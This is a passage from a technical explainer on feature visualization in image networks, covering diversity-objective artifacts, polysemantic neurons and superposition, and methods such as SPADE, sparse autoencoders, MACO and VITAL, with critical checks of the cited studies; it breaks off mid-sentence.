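When the objective is a single neuron, only part of the image can affect the activation. If the diversity term covers the whole image, the program can fill the rest with anything that makes the images differ, without lowering the activation.

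This may have happened in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a study of fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. The article shows pictures for unit 136 made with a diversity objective. The contrast between fine and coarse stays the same in all of them, but other patterns form along the boundary. The article says these are likely outside the neuron's effective receptive field, the part of the image that has a real influence on its activation. It doesn't report a measurement of this, though it would be easy to check by erasing the patterns and running the network again.

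A channel objective leaves less free space because copies of the preferred pattern fill the whole image, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) notes. Lucent maximizes the average activation over every position in the map, according to its *Native Objectives* page.

Averaging a channel's activation over its map can hide local losses, however. If the response is uniform, each of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 map contributes about half a percent of the total. An eye that reduced the activation to zero at ten positions would lower the average by only 5%, and a rule that the average must stay above 90% would allow zero activation at 19 positions. Cadena and colleagues applied their 90% rule to single neurons, so this doesn't affect their results, but anyone using it for a whole channel would need to check the map as well as the average.

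### Testing a suspicious element

If one of four pictures for a supposed fur channel contains eyes, several tests on the pictures can narrow down why.

The easiest check is to run each finished picture through the network and report its activation as a percentage of the highest activation an ordinary search achieved. If a picture without eyes reaches 95%, the channel doesn't need eyes to respond strongly. If the picture with eyes reaches only 60%, it is a poor example of what excites the channel, and its details are weak evidence. Even if the picture with eyes had a high activation, the eyes might not contribute to it, as in the fur example.

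One can also repeat the search from the same random starts with a diversity weight of zero, and then with increasing weights. If the eyes appear at zero, the diversity term didn't introduce them. If they appear only once the activation has begun to fall, the term is probably responsible, although the channel might also have a weaker but real response to eyes. Eyes that appear at a low weight with no loss of activation are the hardest to interpret. They could be a real facet or something the diversity term added, and changing the weight won't distinguish the two.

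Changing the measure of difference gives separate evidence about whether a feature is an artifact. If eyes disappear when the Gram matrix comes from another layer, the original measure probably caused them, though the channel may still respond to eyes. Eyes that persist under several measures are harder to dismiss as an artifact. But measures that use activations from the same network may all be unusually sensitive to eyes, so it helps to include one that doesn't use them, such as pixel distance.

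Elements that stay the same in every picture are better evidence, because they persist even though the diversity term rewards differences. One example is the contrast between fine and coarse patterns for unit 136. The article also argues that if these neurons were sensitive to other patterns, the diverse pictures would probably show signs of them. This argument is weaker, because a search that rewards one kind of difference can miss others. For example, a Gram matrix would barely change under the phase shifts that a complex cell tolerates.

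The most direct test is to remove the eyes and measure the activation again:

- If it stays the same, the eyes weren't contributing in that picture. They might still matter in a picture with less fur.
- If it rises, the eyes were reducing the activation, which strongly suggests that something else in the objective, such as the diversity term, kept them there.
- If it falls, the eyes may have contributed, but the patch that replaced them may also have done damage, for example by adding a sharp edge.

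One can separate the two explanations for a fall in activation by replacing the eyes with several fillings, such as grey, noise and fur copied from elsewhere in the picture, and by also replacing a patch of the same size that contains no eyes. For a channel, the activations near the eyes are more informative than the average over the whole map.

Removal requires someone to decide which element looks suspicious. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* offers a way to let the search find the unimportant areas. The program gives every pixel an opacity between 0 and 1, places the image over a new random background at each step, and maximizes

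$$a\cdot(1-m),$$

where $a$ is the activation and $m$ is the average opacity. Areas that contribute little should become transparent. The article uses this to make new pictures, but one could also keep the colours of a finished picture fixed, drop the diversity term and optimize only the opacity.

A transparent area can still affect the activation. If the average opacity is 0.5, the optimization will make a fully opaque patch that covers 2% of the image transparent as long as this lowers the activation by less than about 4%. An area can also stay opaque just because it covers background noise that would reduce the activation.

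An apparent artifact may reflect the network correctly. For example, the pictures for the high-low frequency detectors show fine patterns only in green and magenta. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* found that the group of earlier neurons supplying the fine-pattern signal also seems to respond slightly to bright greens and magentas, which might explain the colours.

Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still described a bird.

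## What do the pictures show when a neuron responds to unrelated things?

*Feature Visualization* applied a diversity objective to unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, and the resulting pictures showed cats and foxes, but also cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts, as this one seems to. The article took examples like this as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

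The article gives no activations for these pictures, so a reader can't tell whether the unit responds as strongly to cars as to cats. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless cites the article for a neuron that responds with equal intensity to "car shields and cat paws".

### Three explanations for the same pictures

A mixed set of pictures can come from a neuron that detects one concept with many appearances. Cats and foxes could be an example, since both have furry faces with pointed ears. The cars might also belong with them if the neuron responded to something that cat faces and car fronts share, such as two round shapes side by side. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to both toy windmills and dog ears, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. Anyone who labelled its photographs "windmill"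 and "dog" would think the neuron was polysemantic.

The neuron may also really respond to several unrelated concepts, each of which excites it without the others.

Or the search may have blended things that the neuron responds to separately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found this in the fully connected layers of a classifier, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. For one neuron, the search often produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever it started. That neuron seems to respond to different types of image, but the hybrid doesn't show that it responds only when a dog and a bathtub appear together.

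Suppose a neuron's activation is the strength of any cat in the image plus the strength of any car, each at most 1. A cat or a car alone can give an activation of 1, but the two together can give 2. A search for the highest activation therefore produces an image containing both, even if no photograph in the training data does.

A diversity objective only partly undoes this. Suppose the program makes two pictures with the Gram-matrix term, and the comparison layer has one channel for cats and one for cars. At a diversity weight of 0.5, the best pair is still two identical pictures, each with a cat and a car. At a weight of 1, the best pair is a cat with a faint car and a car with a faint cat, where "faint" means about a quarter of full strength. Raising the weight makes the second object fainter but never removes it. If its strength is $t$, it adds $t$ to the activation of each picture, while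 the similarity of the pair is

$$\frac{2t^2}{1+t^4},$$

which is much smaller than $t$ when $t$ is close to zero.

This calculation would give the same numbers for a neuron that detects balls, with "soccer ball" and "golf ball" in place of "cat" and "car". The objective contains only activations and a measure of difference, so it doesn't distinguish two examples of one concept from two unrelated things. Any irrelevant elements that the objective adds make the pictures still harder to sort by concept.

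Telling the explanations apart requires testing images that the set may not contain. If a cat without a car and a car without a cat each excite the neuron strongly, a picture with both is a blend. If two plain round shapes excite it just as strongly, the neuron may detect a single concept.

### How a network can store more features than it has neurons

Superposition is one explanation for why a network would use one neuron for both cats and cars. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat, and its direction is the pattern of activations it produces across the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to compress a list of feature values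 into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

The network had two numbers in which to store five features, and it stored more of them when they were rarer. When the features were usually all present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

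An idealized pentagon shows what this does to a single neuron. Give the features directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart, and treat the two stored numbers as the outputs of two neurons, which may be negative in this example:

| Feature | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 36° | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | 108° | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tree | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lamp | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
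| Car | 324° | 0.81 | −0.59 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to cats and cars and to nothing else, so it looks like a smaller version of unit 55. The information isn't lost, because neuron 2 distinguishes the two. A later neuron can detect cats by computing

$$0.81\,h_1 + 0.59\,h_2 - 0.31$$

and replacing negative results with zero, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two outputs. A cat alone gives 0.69, and each of the other features alone gives 0. If a boat and a car appear together, however, the result is 0.31 although there is no cat. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference. It costs the network little when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur at once.

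A search for the image that most excites neuron 1 does not account for that rarity, so it will again tend to produce a blend of cat and car.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Also, a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can come to respond to several things. In the simplest, the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two neurons are the axes and two features lie at 45° and 135°, the second neuron responds to both with 0.71, even though there are as many neurons as features.

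### A search that finds only one of two regions

A picture can also look clean because the search has missed half of what the neuron responds to. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues built an example in which the right answer is visible, using points on a plane as inputs instead of images. Points inside either of two separate circles of different sizes are labeled 1, and all other points are labeled −1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons until it predicted the labels almost perfectly, and then searched for inputs that maximize its output neuron.

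The search always ended near the centre of the larger circle. Someone who saw only those results would conclude that the neuron detects one region. Depending on its weight and how quickly the activation falls towards the edge, a diversity term might push one point into the smaller circle, or it could spread the points out within the larger one.

SPADE, the method that the paper introduces, gets around this by starting from a particular input. The program makes many altered copies of that input, by cropping it or changing its colours for example, and runs them through the network. For each layer, with inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$, it then looks for weights $\tilde W$, most of them zero, that minimize

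$$\|\tilde W X - Y\|^2.$$

This keeps the connections that matter for the chosen input and removes most of the others. The visualization then runs on the reduced network. When the search started in the smaller circle, it also ended there.

On photographs, the method gave more specific pictures for the output neuron "lighter, igniter" in a ResNet-50. The network had misclassified a photograph of a matchstick and one of a spotlight as this category. The ordinary visualization didn't help explain either error, but visualizing the reduced networks produced a matchstick head for one photograph and a flame for the other.

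The team also tested whether such pictures help people. They took 100 misclassified photographs and marked two regions in each, one relevant to the correct category and one to the predicted category. Volunteers saw a picture of the output neuron for one of these categories and were asked which region activates it. In 746 trials, 24 people chose the expected region 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it. The expected region came from Score-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that matter to a category, applied to the full network. The percentages therefore measure agreement with another interpretation method, which could itself be wrong.

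These pictures still come from an altered network. For the human study, the researchers removed 99% of the weights in the last of ResNet-50's four main blocks. The choice of input image for pruning also matters a great deal. A related test measured how well saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced an answer, located a patch that the researchers had planted in an image. The average score was 90.1 for the full network and 95.6 after pruning for the image being tested, but only 58.3 after pruning for a random image of the same category. To picture one of the things a neuron responds to, SPADE needs an example of it to start from. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues add that SPADE isn't designed to find everything a neuron responds to, and that they need more evidence that it works by separating mixed concepts.

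### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Dreyer and colleagues try to find the separate concepts without choosing an input in advance. They assume that a neuron recognizes unrelated things by way of different neurons in the layer below. For each neuron $k$ they take the 100 ImageNet test photographs that activate it most, and for each photograph they estimate how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

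$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

Here $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of the two neurons, and the derivative measures how sensitive neuron $k$ is to neuron $i$. Each photograph is represented by a list of contributions, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the lists into two groups. Dreyer and colleagues treat each group as a "virtual neuron". In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the method separated printed letters from orcas for one neuron, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs for another.

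K-means returns two groups even for a neuron that detects only one thing, so the split doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. To judge how mixed a neuron is, Dreyer and colleagues use CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. They crop each photograph to the part that matters for the neuron, cluster the CLIP lists of these crops, and compare distances between the two groups with distances within them. By this measure, they find that "a few hundred" of the layer's 2,048 neurons stand out as more polysemantic. They set no cutoff, so this is a rough estimate from a continuous distribution. They also describe three of five randomly sampled neurons as polysemantic. Five neurons are too few to estimate a proportion, but the contrast suggests that the count depends heavily on who or what judges. For instance, CLIP separates the triangle neuron's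 photographs of windmills from those of dogs, while clustering by the lists of contributions keeps them together.

A virtual neuron is a way of sorting photographs and has no activation of its own to maximize. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) therefore change the network itself in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They look for channels that matter to two ImageNet categories. A channel matters to a category if it contributes more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the category's score in at least 75% of the category's training images. For each category, they average the contributions that the channel receives from the layer below. They count the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5.

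Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 meets this test for "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47. To split it, the program sorts its incoming weights into those that matter mainly for clocks, $u$, those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, $v$, and the rest, $s$. It then builds three channels with weights $s+u$, $s+v$ and $s$, and subtracts the last from the sum of the other two:

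$$(s+u)+(s+v)-s = s+u+v.$$

The result equals the original weights, so the network's output stays the same, but each concept now has its own channel. The pictures for channel 1660 showed clock parts and cauliflower patterns together. The new channels gave cleaner pictures, although some cauliflower remained faintly visible in the clock picture.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the split for every channel in the layer that met their criterion. On images of a channel's first category, the matching new channel reached 114% of the original activation on average and the other new channel reached −9%. On images of the second category, the figures were 125% and −21%. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves and don't report how many channels met the criterion. Their method can only separate concepts that belong to different categories, so it could miss a channel that responded to both cat faces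 and cat legs, which are both found in photographs of cats.

Separate inputs don't always mean separate concepts, either. Clustering by inputs could split Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell into several virtual neurons, one for each phase, although most people would say it detects a single thing.

### Scoring how mixed a neuron is

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score that could rank all the neurons in a layer. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, convert them with CLIP and sort them into two to five clusters. The score multiplies three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

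$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S\cdot\hat Q\cdot\hat D.$$

$\hat S$ measures how well separated the clusters are, $\hat Q$ how closely they match the category labels of the images, and $\hat D$ how clearly CLIP can match each cluster to one text description. For each measure, 0.5 is chance level, so a neuron at chance on all three scores 0.125. Gupta and Kumar set no cutoff above which they call a neuron polysemantic, so they don't report how many neurons are.

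In ResNet-50, neurons in the last block scored higher than those in the block before. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth, but $\hat Q$ and $\hat D$ are also higher when clusters match categories and have clear names. One would expect such clusters in later layers even if the neurons there were no more polysemantic.

A more basic problem with $\hat S$ is that one reported result doesn't follow from the procedure as described. To find the chance level, the researchers rotate all the CLIP lists together and measure the clusters again. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards, and $\hat S$ should be near 0.5 for every neuron. Yet they report that $\hat S$ alone perfectly distinguishes real neurons from the chance baseline in the last block. The ranking is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50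 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original order.

To test the clusters on the network itself, the researchers took ten high-scoring neurons and replaced the image patch that activated each one most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly. They take this as proof that the clusters are real features. The result does show that the clusters affect the neuron differently, but a neuron that responds strongly to both concepts should stay highly active when one is swapped for the other. The drop may mean that the surrounding image matters, and it leaves open whether these neurons would respond to either concept in any setting.

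### Are neurons the right things to look at?

All these methods start with a single neuron and separate the things it responds to. If the network stores concepts as directions across many neurons, it might be better to study the directions themselves. An early experiment suggested that single neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most activate a neuron with those that score highest on a random direction, which is a random weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. In both a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron.

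They judged this by eye, and people are good at finding something that a row of images has in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They used a collection of images in which people had marked the areas showing each of 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects. For each channel they kept only the positions with the top 0.5% of activations and measured how well these overlapped with the marked areas:

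$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. A random rotation was then applied to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each channel with a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer holds the same information, because the next layer could reverse the rotation, so only the match between single channels and human concepts got worse. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found a significant drop both for AlexNet trained on scenes and for AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

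The two findings are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the top images share something, while Bau and colleagues counted how many different labelled concepts the channels pick out. Random directions could each look meaningful and still match the same few concepts. *Feature Visualization* agrees with both findings, reporting from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

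Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect neurons to do better than random directions. A typical layer replaces negative values with zero separately for each neuron, which makes the neurons' directions different from all others and may encourage features to line up with them. But other directions could still be better than the neurons. Bau and colleagues also keep only one label per channel, so a channel that responded to both cats and cars could be labeled as just a cat detector.

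Directions may be imperfect units of analysis too. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens (2022)* points out that scaling up all the activations in a layer by the same factor may switch some neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction could have different effects at different strengths.

### What sparse autoencoders change

Random directions are a poor way to look for concepts, and sparse autoencoders search for better ones. They approximate a layer's activations $h$ as

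$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\,d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the strength of the dictionary direction $d_j$ in the current image. Training keeps most of the $f_j$ at zero. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons, as superposition would require.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the early layers of the network that contains unit 55. Earlier work on single neurons had found a family of curve detectors with gaps, and the autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that respond to fewer things. A study of single neurons would have missed the additional curve detectors because no neuron corresponds to them.

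Hesse and colleagues object that an autoencoder only approximates the original network and doesn't explain what an individual neuron does. They also cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states its finding, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If the features change from one training run to the next, a feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence about which features the network itself uses.

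The autoencoder doesn't label the features it finds, so someone still has to work out what each one means. There are more features than neurons, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) leaves automated interpretation and a display of all the features at once to future work. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they understand the features better than they understand neurons.

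To picture a feature, we maximize $f_j$ instead of a neuron's activation, and the search can go wrong in the same ways. In the pentagon example, the cat detector is a correctly chosen direction, but its value is 0.69 for a cat alone and 1.31 for a cat with a boat and a car, so the image that maximizes it contains all three.

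## Can natural images supply the variety without the artifacts?

Photographs can supply variety without a diversity objective. If a neuron responds to photographs of both red and green peppers, a program can make one picture for each group. The program can also use photographs to keep its pictures close to what images normally look like, a constraint called a natural-image prior. The prior suppresses noise, but it can also add things the neuron doesn't respond to, so for each method below we need to know what came from the network and what from the prior.

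### Starting the search from a group of photographs

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* changes little except where the search begins. When a search starts from random noise, different parts of the image may develop towards different facets, which gives a mixture. To avoid this, the program starts from a blurred average of similar photographs. For an output neuron of CaffeNet, such as "bell pepper", it works as follows:

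1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the category through the network and record the activations of layer fc7, which gives 4,096 numbers per photograph.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar lists close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
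5. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from each average, with a smoothness penalty and random shifts.

For the bell-pepper neuron, the ten starting points produced pictures that included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "grocery store" neuron gave rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For a neuron inside the network, the program clusters the 1,000 photographs that activate it most, out of 50,000 validation photographs. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed at first in rotation or colour, and in later layers in the kind of object.

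The network labelled two of the grocery-store pictures "custard apple" and "fig", ranking "grocery store" second. These pictures show that rows of fruit activate the neuron, but not what distinguishes a grocery store from a pile of figs.

The starting image influences the result but doesn't fully determine it. When the search started from a blend of two photographs, such as a close-up of ostrich heads and a distant view of ostriches on grass, it usually produced one type or the other, not a hybrid. But starting from a stuffed or sliced pepper produced a whole pepper. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be easier for the search to reach. The absence of a facet from the visualizations is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron ignores it. For the "ostrich" neuron, some clusters of strongly activating photographs consisted mostly of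 other animals, but searches that started from these clusters often produced ostriches anyway, so those visualizations missed the neuron's response to other animals.

Starting the search from an average image can also add content. A version of the search that favours central objects drew a milk can with no relevant setting when it started from noise. It drew a milk can on a table when it started from an average image with a blurry brown surface. The researchers present this as an improvement, and it is a better picture, but the table is doubtful evidence about the neuron because the brown surface was there before the search began.

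This is still a cleaner way to get variety than a diversity objective, because the score doesn't reward adding an eye just to make one picture unlike another. But the method can't look for facets that are absent from the photographs. An ordinary collection might contain hardly any examples of an important facet, as with the mouse neurons that Ding and colleagues studied. Someone also has to choose the number of clusters.

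In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP by choosing facets by theme, such as faces or written text. For each theme, they trained a simple classifier on activations inside the network to separate images of that theme from other images. They then used the classifier's weights to steer the search, so one neuron could get both a face picture and a text picture. This makes it easy to compare neurons by theme, but a steered search may draw a face for a neuron that hardly responds to faces, so the neuron's activation on each picture needs checking.

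### Letting a generator draw the picture

A stronger prior limits the search to images that a second network can draw. In Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, that second network is a generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $y$ into an image. Its training had two main goals. It had to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in CaffeNet's layer fc6, and its reconstructions had to fool another network that was learning to tell them from photographs. To visualize a neuron, the program leaves the generator unchanged and searches for

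$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;\big[a(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|\big],$$

with $\lambda=0.005$. It also keeps each number in $y$ within a range based on the activations that real photographs produce. The gradient runs from the neuron back through the image and the generator to $y$, so each step changes the generator's instructions and never an individual pixel.

The resulting pictures of output neurons look almost like photographs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture made for a lawn-mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that grass affects the neuron's activation.

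That argument would be stronger without the generator. ImageNet contains many pictures of lawn mowers on lawns, so a generator trained on it may be poor at drawing one anywhere else. Nguyen and colleagues say they have evidence that the overall layout of their pictures doesn't come from the generator. Even if they are right, a particular element such as the grass could still come from the generator.

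Their pictures were best for CaffeNet, whose activations the generator had learned to invert. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet, although both classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than CaffeNet does. The generator may suit CaffeNet best, or gradients may deteriorate as they pass through a deeper network. Either way, a worse picture doesn't mean that the ResNet neuron has learned a less definite concept.

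A generator can hide features as well as add them. This one produced poor images of human and animal faces, so the image for a hidden neuron that detects faces might not look like a face. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its image was, and they chose the settings that gave the best-looking images.

### Fixing how much fine detail an image contains

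In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object that using a generator makes it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the prior's. They looked for a constraint that contains less information about objects.

They first examined why the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* works badly on recent networks. For a vision transformer, it produced pictures with much more fine detail than photographs have. They didn't see this excess with older networks such as VGG.

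In the Fourier description, each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks and troughs fall. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. The new method, called MACO, therefore sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and searches only for the phases:

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right),\qquad \varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\;\mathbb E_\tau\big[a(\tau(x))\big].$$

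Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\tau$ is a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, with some added noise. $\mathbb E_\tau$ is the average over these random changes. The search takes 256 steps and adjusts half as many numbers as one that also changes the magnitudes.

The average magnitudes record how much coarse and fine detail photographs contain, but not that birds tend to sit on branches, so MACO has no learned association that would lead it to add a branch, as a generator might. However, MACO can only shift the waves and can't change their strength. Every picture therefore has the same total contrast, and any contrast that doesn't help activate the neuron still appears somewhere in the image. MACO also can't produce the best picture for a neuron that responds most to fine stripes across the whole image, because that would require one fine wave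 to be far stronger than average.

Fel and colleagues add a transparency mask to deal with irrelevant areas. During the search they record how strongly the gradient acts on each part of the image, and afterwards they fade the parts where it was weak. This adds almost no computation, since the search already computes the gradient.

Fel and colleagues compared methods on 500 output neurons from each of three networks, in part by testing whether six other classifiers recognized the pictures. For a ResNet, the six recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures, but only 20% to 64% of those made with the ordinary Fourier method. This is good evidence that MACO pictures look like their categories to more than one network. However, the test favours features that many classifiers share. If one network has learned to recognize dumbbells by the arm that holds them, an accurate picture would include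 the arm, and other classifiers might well reject it. Fel and colleagues make a similar point about all their scores: an image may have to depart from natural statistics to show a misleading cue that a network relies on, and it would then score worse.

Higher activation also came with less realism. In one vision transformer, removing the random crops and then the noise raised the output neurons' average activation from 5.1 to 11.7, but moved the pictures further from real photographs of the category. Realism therefore doesn't guarantee that a picture faithfully shows what a neuron responds to.

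Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people which of two partly covered versions of a photograph an output neuron would respond to more. People who saw MACO pictures chose correctly more often than those who saw ordinary Fourier pictures or no pictures. Fourier pictures gave no significant advantage over no pictures. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with unmasked MACO pictures as with no pictures, and about twice as high with the mask. The study covered 19 categories, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". A picture helps with these neurons as soon as the viewer can name the object, so the result may not carry over to neurons inside the network.

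### Matching the activations of reference photographs

*VITAL* mostly abandons maximization and instead optimizes an image to produce the same range of activations in the network as a set of reference images. For an output neuron, the references are 50 random photographs of its category. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

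The comparison works channel by channel. The program lists a channel's activations at all positions in the image and sorts them by size. It does the same for each reference photograph and averages the sorted lists. If $h_{(k),c}(x)$ is the $k$-th smallest activation of channel $c$, and $\bar h_{(k),c}$ is the average of that value over the references, the search reduces

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{k}\big(h_{(k),c}(x)-\bar h_{(k),c}\big)^2$$

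in several layers at once. A picture crowded with dog heads would have too many high values in the dog-head channels and would score badly, whereas activation maximization often rewards such repetition.

For neurons inside the network, the program first multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target neuron. For a beak detector, channels that respond only to the surrounding grass get a relevance score close to zero, so they barely affect the match. This directly addresses one kind of artifact if the relevance scores are right.

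Output neurons normally get no such weighting. In ResNet-50 the program matches five blocks of layers that all come before the output layer, so the output neuron's own weights play no part. If someone swapped the weights for "zebra" and "ambulance", the network would confuse the two categories, but the method would draw the same pictures. The pictures show the features that photographs of a category share in the earlier layers, which may not be the features the output neuron uses. When the researchers added relevance scores for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed little besides the cap and its colour. They describe the choice as a trade-off, because people find the whole mushroom easier to understand.

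The main comparison used all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with three pictures per category. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | ResNet-50 names the category | CLIP names the category | Distance from real photographs (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| Distribution matching (*VITAL*) | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
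| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

FID compares activations from the pictures with activations from photographs, so methods that match such activations have an advantage. DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximizes the category's score and also matches summary statistics of the activations. The CLIP column is the most informative because CLIP was not used to make the pictures. Distribution matching scores almost as high there as photographs do.

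The figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with those from Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognized more than 80% of MACO pictures made for a ResNet. Here, even the network the pictures were made for recognized only 29%. The two teams used different versions of the ResNet and different optimizers, so part of the gap between methods in the table may come from how the researchers ran MACO.

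A test on 90 neurons in ResNet-50 raises the same doubt. The researchers compared the activation from each picture with that from the 50 real images that excite the neuron most. MACO pictures produced the higher activation in about 26% of comparisons, and distribution-matching pictures in about 56%. A method that maximizes activation should beat photographs easily, as it did for the face area that Bladon and Bent studied. Either the constraints greatly reduced the activation MACO could reach, or its settings did not suit these neurons.

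#### How much depends on the references

In one experiment, the researchers added photographs from outside the category to the reference set. CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% with no such photographs to 47% with 20. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 99.8%, so checking the network's own answers would not have shown that the references had become worse.

The sorting step discards position, so activations of 0, 3, 0 and 1 at four positions count as a perfect match for 1, 0, 3 and 0. It also treats channels separately, so unlike a Gram matrix it doesn't record which channels respond at the same place. The deeper layers restore some of this information, because their channels respond to whole arrangements. Still, the reported failures are what one would expect from losing it. The method had trouble with complicated scenes such as an ambulance, gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure, and did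 not clearly show a scorpion or a water snake for one vision transformer.

Averaging the sorted lists creates another problem. If half the references show burritos and half show dogs, the average includes a moderate amount of both, and the picture may be a blend. For one such channel in ResNet-50, number 485, the researchers clustered the patches first and made a separate picture for each cluster. They also divided the photographs of three ImageNet categories into ten clusters each, and the resulting pictures covered different kinds of image within a category. This variety is also limited to what the photographs contain.

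#### What people made of the pictures

In the first of two user studies, 58 people did three tasks. They rated how well pictures matched a category name, rated how well pictures of inner neurons matched the crops that excite those neurons most, and described some pictures in their own words. Distribution matching did best in all three. The ratings for inner neurons are weak evidence, because the method builds its pictures to resemble such crops. The descriptions are more convincing, because people had no category name to guide them. A language model scored how close each description was to the true category. The typical score for distribution matching was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, and its weakest pictures scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the weakest pictures from the other methods.

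The second study had 42 participants and followed the covered-photograph task that Fel and colleagues used. For nine inner neurons, people chose correctly 95.2% of the time with distribution matching, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. These percentages fit 126 answers per method, in which case distribution matching beat MACO by eight answers. For four output neurons, distribution matching and DeepInversion both reached 100%. The paper doesn't report a control group that saw no visualizations. In a pilot version of Fel and colleagues' task, such a group was right 83% of the time, mostly because the covered areas gave the answer away. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the 95% is due to the visualizations.

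### Sampling images instead of seeking the maximum

Every method so far returns one picture per search. Zhou and colleagues propose to draw many images at random, in such a way that images that excite the neuron come up more often. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ the activation it produces. They sample from

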